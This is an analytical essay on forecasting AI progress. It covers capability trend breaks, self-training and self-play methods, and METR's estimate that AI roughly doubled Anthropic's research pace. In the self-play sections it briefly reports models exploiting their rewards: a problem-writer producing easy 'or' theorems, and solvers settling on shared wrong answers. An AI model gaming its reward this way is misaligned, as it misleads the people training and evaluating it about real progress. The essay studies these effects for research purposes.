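Two models released in 2026 have raised the possibility of a second trend break. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company estimated how much its internal index, AECI, had sped up, and the answer depended heavily on where it placed the break:

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
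| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The claim that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two comes from the second row, since two months at 4.3 times the old rate equal 8.6 months. But the steeper slope depends on only one new model. The fitted line rises by about 11 points in those two months, while the two models on Anthropic's chart are only about 8 points apart, which would be six months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was back on the old trend. Anthropic didn't know whether the faster rate would continue.

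Epoch AI's published trend doesn't include Mythos Preview, but it does include Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June. Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend line. If Mythos Preview was equally capable in April, it was 3 points above the line then, or about two and a half months ahead. A company can show a model a few months early or late, which is enough to make it look like a break in the trend.

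Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model had jumped about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but showed no clear practical gain in discovering them. So the model may well have jumped ahead in one skill while staying close to the trend overall.

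### Claude Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 is somewhat stronger evidence of a new break. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The expected score on the reasoning-era trend was 167.9, and the 90% prediction interval ended at 173.9. Fable 5.2 was just above that interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues called it "just one data point".

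Part of the gap may come from changes in the scale. Epoch AI fitted the trend to scores from 1 September, and the ratings of the newest models have risen since. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Fable 5.1 had 166, and by November Astra had 169. Epoch AI also switched to a new statistical method that autumn, although it says this moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average. If ratings drifted upwards by 2 or 3 points in total, Fable 5.2 would be 3 or 4 points above a trend fitted to the new scores, well inside the interval.

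On the other hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Two companies reaching this level within weeks makes it less likely that the score was a fluke of one model. We will need several more releases to tell whether the slope has changed again, just as the last change didn't become clear until o1. Using internal data, METR has separately estimated that Anthropic's progress sped up after late 2025.

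### Jumps in single skills

A smooth index can hide sudden changes in what models can do. Epoch AI shows that the S-curve relating score to ability is steep for some benchmarks in ECI. On a hypothetical benchmark with a steepness of 0.5 per ECI point, a model 4 points below the benchmark's difficulty would score 12%, and a model 4 points above it would score 88%. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in about seven months, compared with 15 months at the old rate.

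Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a real case like this. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty level. The index rose by an average of about 7 points every six months during that period. To predict the change, someone who had forecast the index perfectly would still have needed to know where the game lay on the scale and how steep its curve was.

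Models also differ in ways that a single score doesn't measure. When Astra led the index with 166, it scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals five months of progress.

### The choice of benchmarks

Like AECI, ECI depends on which tests it contains. The WeirdML result suggests that a focus on subjects where RL is usually applied could account for some of the acceleration. Epoch AI has planned to let users choose their own benchmarks, which would show how much the slope depends on the selection. Test quality is also a concern. Of eight benchmarks covered in Epoch AI's October 2026 reviews, the reviewers verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

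Epoch AI has also tested the models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. There are no comparable results for models from 2023, so progress on such work may also have sped up, and the finding doesn't show that the acceleration is an illusion. But even if the index stays exactly on its trend line, we can't tell much from a forecast of 170 or 180 points about when a model will be able to do a particular job.

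## Does training on a model's own output improve it predictably?

Overall capability trends combine every source of progress, so we can't use them to tell how regular any single source is. For self-generated data, the answer depends mostly on what checks the data before a model trains on it. Researchers have studied three set-ups:

- Unfiltered output: a model writes text, and the developer trains the next model on all of it.
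- Filtered output: a model answers problems that people wrote, a checker discards the answers that seem wrong, and the model trains on the rest. The model can check its own answers, or an outside program can do it.
- Self-play: a model also writes the problems. In board games the rules settle who has won, but a problem that a language model invents may be ambiguous, useless or impossible.

Models tend to get worse when trained on their own unfiltered output. If they check their own answers, they get better for a few rounds and then stop improving. The longest runs of steady improvement use an outside checker, but nobody seems to have tested whether gains in early rounds can predict gains in later ones.

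### Unfiltered output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to model collapse, in which models get gradually worse as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

Suppose a rare word makes up one in a million words of human text, and a model has learned this rate exactly. If the model writes a million words for the next model to train on, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears. The next model then has no example of it, and neither does any later model in the chain.

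In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that collapse does not occur if developers add each model's output to the real data instead of replacing the real data. The human text containing the rare word then stays in every training set, although its share shrinks. If each round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text, the human share falls to a half after one round and a tenth after nine.

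Even when accumulating synthetic data in this way prevents collapse, it can still produce a worse model than training on the real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). Another remedy, adding only the latest model's output to the real data, works if the synthetic share is small. We shouldn't expect either remedy to improve the model, because a model's unfiltered output contains no new information about which outputs are good.

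### Producing and checking answers

A filter can supply that information if it can tell good answers from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied models that filter their own answers. They measured how much the filter helps before any training takes place:

Gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all its answers)

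The relative gap is the share of the possible improvement that the filter achieves. Song and colleagues calculated it for each question and then averaged the results.

In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers. Fifty are right, 30 are wrong in ways the model can recognise, and 20 are wrong but look right to it. It discards the 30 it recognises as wrong. Of the 70 it keeps, 50 are right, so accuracy rises from 50% to 71%. That rise is a gap of 21 points, and the relative gap is 43%. If the model learns to imitate the kept answers perfectly, about 71 of its next 100 answers will be right, and the other 29 will be wrong but look right to it. It will then keep all 100, so the gap will be zero. A model can improve itself this way only while it is better at judging answers than at producing them.

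Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mainly on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Each model generated 128 answers per problem and checked them in one of several ways, such as writing an evaluation of an answer and then scoring it.

With this scoring method, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope differed between model families. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, it was 0.6 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), 2.8 for the next smallest, and about 2 for the two largest. Larger models are better at checking answers, but they also make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are harder to spot.

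The gap also varied greatly by task. On factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but its gap was below one point. A model that hasn't learned a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the gap was close to zero for Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, but 17 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have wrongly concluded that self-training doesn't help with sudoku.

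Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of answering, filtering and training with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size, so models with more pretraining did not keep improving for more rounds. Some of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came only from learning to present answers in the required format. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also fell, as it often did in Yue and colleagues' RL experiments. A model may discard correct answers that it rarely produces and then stop producing them.

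### A formula for the closing gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed a formula for how this kind of training slows down. They measured the gap in uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an answer. S is the average uncertainty of its ordinary answers, and V is the average for the answers it selects as the best of 16. They assumed that both fall at speeds proportional to a driving force E, which depends on the gap G = S − V:

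dS/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE, where E = kG − b

Here α, β, k and b are constants. If α is larger than β, ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones and the gap narrows:

G(t) = G_∞ + (G₀ − G_∞) · e^(−rt)

G₀ is the gap at the start, G_∞ = b/k is the gap that remains at the end, and r = k(α − β) is the rate at which the gap closes. t is the number of epochs (passes through the training problems). If r is 0.25, the part of the gap that can close shrinks by 22% per epoch, and 8% of it is left after ten epochs.

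The formula fitted ten epochs of training well, explaining more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for the small model Phi-4-mini. Over the same training, that model's accuracy on MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. But when Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini trained on MATH, their uncertainty kept falling after their accuracy had started to fall, so an accurate forecast of uncertainty would not have predicted the drop in accuracy.

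Answers from a stronger model can raise the limit on self-improvement. When Llama-3.2-3B also trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, its final accuracy on MATH problems averaged 52.5%, compared with 49.2% without them. It made little difference whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout. They didn't help on the easier GSM8K, where the small model could already reach 89% by itself.

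### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Even with a perfect checker, a model eventually learns all it can from a fixed set of problems. In self-play, it can write harder problems as it improves.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves small programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python runs each proposed program twice to check that the output is the same, and later checks the model's answer. The model's reward for writing a task is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. A task that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.75.

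The training used no human-written problem set, although the models were already pretrained. The table shows the average score on external coding and mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Much of the gain was in mathematics, although the self-training used only code. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off around 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. Three model sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, which Zhao and colleagues left to future work.

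*R-Zero* (2025) uses two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and no outside checker. The Challenger earns rewards for questions that the Solver answers inconsistently. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks, an average of about 2.2 per round.

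As the method succeeds, its questions get harder and the majority vote that labels them is wrong more often. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the labels the Solver learns from fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds, while PasoDoble, a later system that bases its problems on a store of pretraining knowledge, keeps improving for longer.

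### Leaks in the filter

Absolute Zero uses Python both to filter the problems that enter training and to check the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two roles. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs and was trained to predict their output. A program passed the filter only if it ran properly and gave the same output twice. The model was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. Its accuracy before training was about 14%.

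| Filter on problems | Answers marked by | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On | Python | 71% |
| On | Agreement | 67% |
| Off | Python | Below 1% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% |

With the filter on, the model improved even when nothing outside the model marked its answers. Without the filter, neither way of marking prevented collapse. Marking by agreement gives the highest reward when all 16 answers to a problem match, whether or not they are right, so the model settled on shared wrong answers. Marking by Python failed because the training set filled with programs whose output changed from one run to the next. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language where every program has exactly one output, marking by the interpreter prevented collapse even without the filter, though the model didn't improve much.

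They then let a fixed share of the bad programs through the filter while marking by agreement. Accuracy was 65.1% when 20% got through, but 0.4% when 40% did. A developer extrapolating from the smaller shares would have had no reason to expect this drop. A broader average of test scores didn't reveal the failure either, since it was still slightly above its starting level when 40% got through.

With a leak of only 5%, test accuracy hardly changed, but there was a warning sign in the training data, where the gap between the model's agreement with itself and its actual accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps, then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it had dropped to 42%, compared with 67% for the strict run. A run with the same leak from the start ended better,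 so chance may explain part of the drop.

The strict filter prevented collapse, but progress still stalled. The model improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of its proposed problems were entering the training set.

### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that earlier systems stalled because the problem-writer learned to exploit its reward by writing problems that were suitably difficult but taught the solver nothing useful. They tested a remedy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof.

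One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, tried to prove 3,323 theorems. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a second copy wrote a simpler, related one for practice. A third copy, the Guide, scored the practice theorem for relevance and clarity. Without the Guide, over 80% of practice theorems eventually had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or". The solver could prove more of these theorems, but this did not help it prove more of the original ones.

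The complete system kept solving new theorems over 200 rounds. It proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never solved, and it overtook a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each theorem. That comparison favours self-play, because the system's own smaller model had practised on the same theorems for many rounds.

Bailey and colleagues fitted the S-curve from the ScaleRL study to the share of theorems solved so far. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. When they refitted the curve without the last 30% of the data, the ceiling fell by only 1.6%.

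This is the closest that research on self-play comes to an early forecast, but it tests whether the ceiling is stable, not how well the shorter fit predicted the missing results. It also extends the data by a factor of only about 1.4. The curve counts every theorem the model has ever solved, so it can't fall even if the model forgets how to prove some of them. The share of theorems the model could prove within eight fresh attempts also rose steadily, which suggests that this forgetting did not happen.

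### A power law without human data

The closest match to pretraining comes from *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), which starts with two untrained networks. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, is trained to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

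RL rewards the generator for programs whose output pushes the learner further in the direction it has been improving. The researchers first considered rewarding hard-to-predict output, but random bytes are hard to predict and the learner learns nothing from them.

The learner's loss on data it had never trained on, including English text, images, speech and music, followed a power law plus a floor. OpenAI used the same form to forecast GPT-4's loss. The exponents were similar to those other researchers have found when training directly on such data. Loss fell much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random distribution instead of a generator that adapts.

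As with AlphaZero-style training, the curve is smooth even though the system has no fixed dataset and its progress changes what it learns next. Like pretraining, however, this training provides a signal at every token and a wide variety of patterns to learn.

Several choices make the curve look more regular than an ordinary training run would. The curve includes only models that beat every model trained with less compute, so it can't rise. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the training settings partly by measuring loss on real web text and DNA, although the networks never trained on either. Their largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and they did not use small runs to forecast larger ones. Self-play also can't teach a model facts about the world, such as the name of a country's capital.

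### What an outside checker changes

No published study appears to fit a curve to early rounds of self-training, predict the later rounds and report the error. Sun, Liang and colleagues recommend using the first few epochs to decide how long to train, but they validated their formula by fitting it to all ten epochs. The evidence that self-training improves models predictably is therefore weaker than the evidence for RL on a fixed set of problems, where Khatri and colleagues checked a forecast at twice the compute used to fit the curve.

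When a model checks its own answers, a developer can make a rougher forecast. In Song and colleagues' experiments, improvement stopped after two or three rounds at every model size, so the developer could reasonably expect the next model to stop at about the same point. This plateau is regular, but it differs from the long, steady decline of pretraining loss.

An outside checker removes the cause of that plateau. In the earlier example, unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) could reject the 20 wrong answers that look right to the model. The training would then be essentially the same as the RL in the ScaleRL study, which also plateaued eventually.

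Self-play can supply more problems, but a checker can't ensure that the new ones are worth solving. Lean, for example, can verify a proof of a pointless theorem. How long progress lasts therefore depends on whether the model keeps writing useful problems, which none of the fitted curves measures directly.

Developers often use a language model to judge work that programs can't easily check. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the judge's competence then limits the quality of the reward. Researchers are trying to train better judges, but when a model learns to judge from its own output, its existing competence limits the quality of that training too.

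## Would AI-automated research keep progress on a predictable path?

AI-automated research creates a feedback loop in which better models help find better training methods, which produce the next models. When a model trains on its own output, the feedback instead comes through the data. Pretraining curves can't show how the research loop behaves, because people chose the methods behind those curves and the models' ability had little effect on how fast better methods arrived.

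In the simplest model of AI-automated research, progress follows a smooth path that steadily departs from any line fitted to its early part. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Some historical estimates imply that it would speed up, and others that it would slow down. In November 2026, METR published the first detailed assessment from inside a leading company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the benefits of RL later than OpenAI did.

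### A model of the feedback loop

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research effort so far. The simplest assumption is that

S = R^r

Each doubling of cumulative effort then doubles the software r times. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling S lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Effort per month is therefore proportional to S:

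dR/dt = kS

where k is a constant. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one, but the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last at r = 0.7, and 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2. The table shows how many months it takes to reach each level if the first doubling takes a year.

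| Software level (start = 1) | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| 8 | 50 | 36 | 32 |
| 32 | 119 | 60 | 48 |
| 1,024 | 642 | 120 | 75 |

None of these paths has a jump, but extrapolating from early progress can still give a wrong forecast. If a forecaster at r = 1.2 draws a straight line through the first two doublings on a logarithmic chart, they will expect the tenth doubling at month 113. It comes at month 75, when the software is about ten times better than they forecast. At r = 0.7, the same method gives a forecast of ten doublings in under 12 years, but they take 53 years.

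Someone who knew r could forecast all three paths, but r would be hard to estimate from early progress. To tell r = 1.2 from r = 1 after two doublings, a forecaster would have to notice that the second doubling took 10.7 months instead of 12.

The formula can't hold forever. At r = 1.2, it implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, so r would have to fall as software approached physical limits.

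### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. If the input doubles every 24 months and the compute needed for a given result halves every 18, r is 24/18, or 1.33.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI developed methods for such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.4 for computer vision, which would mean accelerating progress, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean slowing progress.

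Both are uncertain. Nobody records the total effort that goes into a field, so estimates rely on proxies, such as the number of people publishing. In computer vision, the compute available for experiments was also growing. If that compute produced part of the improvement, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discussed such corrections for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Growth in computing power supported past progress, so r should be lower if the stock of chips is fixed. But r should be higher because better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, and because the vision data leave out improvements made after pretraining. Davidson's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that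 range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. The history of software therefore gives little basis for predicting whether progress would speed up or slow down.

### Would experiments run short of compute?

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed. Economists often write the combined effort E from labour L and experiment compute C as:

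E = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose σ is 0.5, labour and compute have equal weight, and compute stays fixed. Ten times as much labour then raises effort only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no such limit.

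At σ = 1, effort is E = L^a · C^(1−a). With a = 0.55, ten times the labour raises effort 3.5-fold. In the feedback model, each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, that is 1.22 times as long, compared with 0.89 when compute doesn't matter. A moderate shortage of compute is therefore enough to make progress slow down instead of speeding up, unless r is above 1.8.

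Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research compute, σ was about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace compute, but it fell to about zero, meaning labour could hardly replace compute, when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its best models.

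Four companies are a small sample, and outsiders have to estimate much of their research spending. The more basic problem is that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to be large. Epoch AI's researchers have tended to take the compute bottleneck more seriously than Forethought's. Davidson has argued that capable automated researchers could choose experiments better, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. The historical data can't settle this because no company in the sample greatly increased its labour without also increasing its compute.

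### METR at Anthropic

The Anthropic data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models and controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests and remove any non-public information from the published version.

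The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating them by when most employees could use them.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
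| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The second row gives results under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The members of the METR team did not all agree on the overall figure, which applies to well-specified tasks because those are what the benchmarks contain.

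The result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The later internal models make that reading hard to maintain, but there may still have been a smaller step. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one then fitted quite well.

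METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Someone would need this material to estimate r or σ for Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obstacle likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check the analysis of bottlenecks behind that finding.

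### How much did AI contribute?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

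In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had already criticised the company's surveys in its review of the February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions (METR, 2026). Even if employees do work 12 times faster, that would not mean the company progresses 12 times faster. If 60% of a project's time is spent on work that AI speeds up 12-fold and the other 40% is spent waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only 2.2 times faster.

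Records of code are more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

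A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only four months apart. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models speed up research work, but it comes from a pilot with one clearly defined task.

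A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure:

1. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
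2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding software improvements, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about tenfold.

Suppose that research effort used to double every year. For software to keep improving at twice the old rate, effort has to quadruple every year. If people and chips still provide only a doubling, the contribution from AI has to double every year to maintain that rate. AI's contribution may therefore be growing rapidly even if progress looks steady after a trend break.

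The tenfold figure is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but neither number is reliable enough for the agreement to mean much. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) questions this assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and METR's finding on training compute doesn't exclude that. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed compute, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. If both inputs grow together, doubling each is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% reduces AI's contribution to 44%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half.

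The argument is based on what Anthropic would want to do, so records of the company's research compute could confirm or refute it. If the argument is right, the self-improvement loop depends on buying chips. Progress would then be easier to forecast, because chips take time to make and install, and governments could limit it more easily.

### What the doubling implies for the model

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. He revised the first link most, because a moderate rise in ECI had brought a large rise in labour. The feedback model assumes that doubling the software doubles the labour. If it quadruples the labour, each doubling in the compute-limited example above takes 0.83 times as long as the last, rather than 1.22 times,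 so progress speeds up.

On the second link, Davidson thinks a doubling of speed without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. In the example with σ = 0.5, that doubling would have required unlimited labour. Compute could still run short later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would need bigger training runs to discover them. He revised the third link slightly upwards, on the grounds that RL had made progress easier for a given amount of effort.

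Davidson concluded that full automation would come sooner than he had thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "still could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects automation to make progress two to three times faster. In the feedback model, a speed-up without continued acceleration corresponds to r below 1 with a large one-off increase in effort. The trend would steepen sharply and then gradually flatten, so a line fitted just after it steepened would predict too much progress.

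There is no direct evidence yet of how fully automated AI research would progress. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In a survey for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those forecasts have not resolved yet, but 8% seems too low given a doubling by 2026.

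### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. As Cotra summarises it, the company must see capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the twofold threshold.

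Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement is evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect, since a company has legal reasons to be careful in such a filing. It does not independently confirm that a doubling has already happened or that AI caused it.

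### One speed-up per company

Soon after METR's assessment, the writer nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in a new comment on a 2024 LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment starts from the 2024 trend break in ECI, when the best score began to rise about twice as fast. Split by company, the scores show that the speed-up came from OpenAI. OpenAI moved ahead of its competitors, so for a while the overall trend was almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

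Anthropic had its own break in late 2025, which is visible in the public index. As far as the sparse scores show, it was much like OpenAI's, in that the slope suddenly doubled and the trend was roughly straight before and after. Anthropic had been progressing slightly faster than OpenAI before their breaks, so it was also slightly faster afterwards, and it caught up and took the lead.

Nobody attributed the 2024 break to AI doing research, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. If RL had doubled the industry's rate of progress and AI help had then doubled it again, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company's rate doubled once. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be explained by large-scale RL on reasoning, which took effect there a year later than at OpenAI.

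METR's figures offer some support for the idea that Anthropic was partly catching up. The acceleration shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, as we would expect in that case, because the baseline then includes OpenAI's faster progress since 2024. METR suggests other explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. But METR acknowledges that a slow stretch before late 2025 would also make the later speed-up look larger.

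In a text from around April 2026 that andsoitis reposted on a forum, Anthropic attributed its recent gains, an earlier part of the acceleration, to specific human advances "made without meaningful assistance from the models then available". METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule out late RL, since a company can shift compute from pretraining to RL without making its total compute grow faster.

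The late arrival of RL does not easily explain the break. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in February 2025, many months before the break. It scored 10.5 points higher on AECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same pretraining loss and was released eight months earlier. That gain almost exactly matches the pace of Anthropic's old trend. RL was therefore already contributing before the break, so the late change would have to be a much larger scale-up of RL rather than its introduction.

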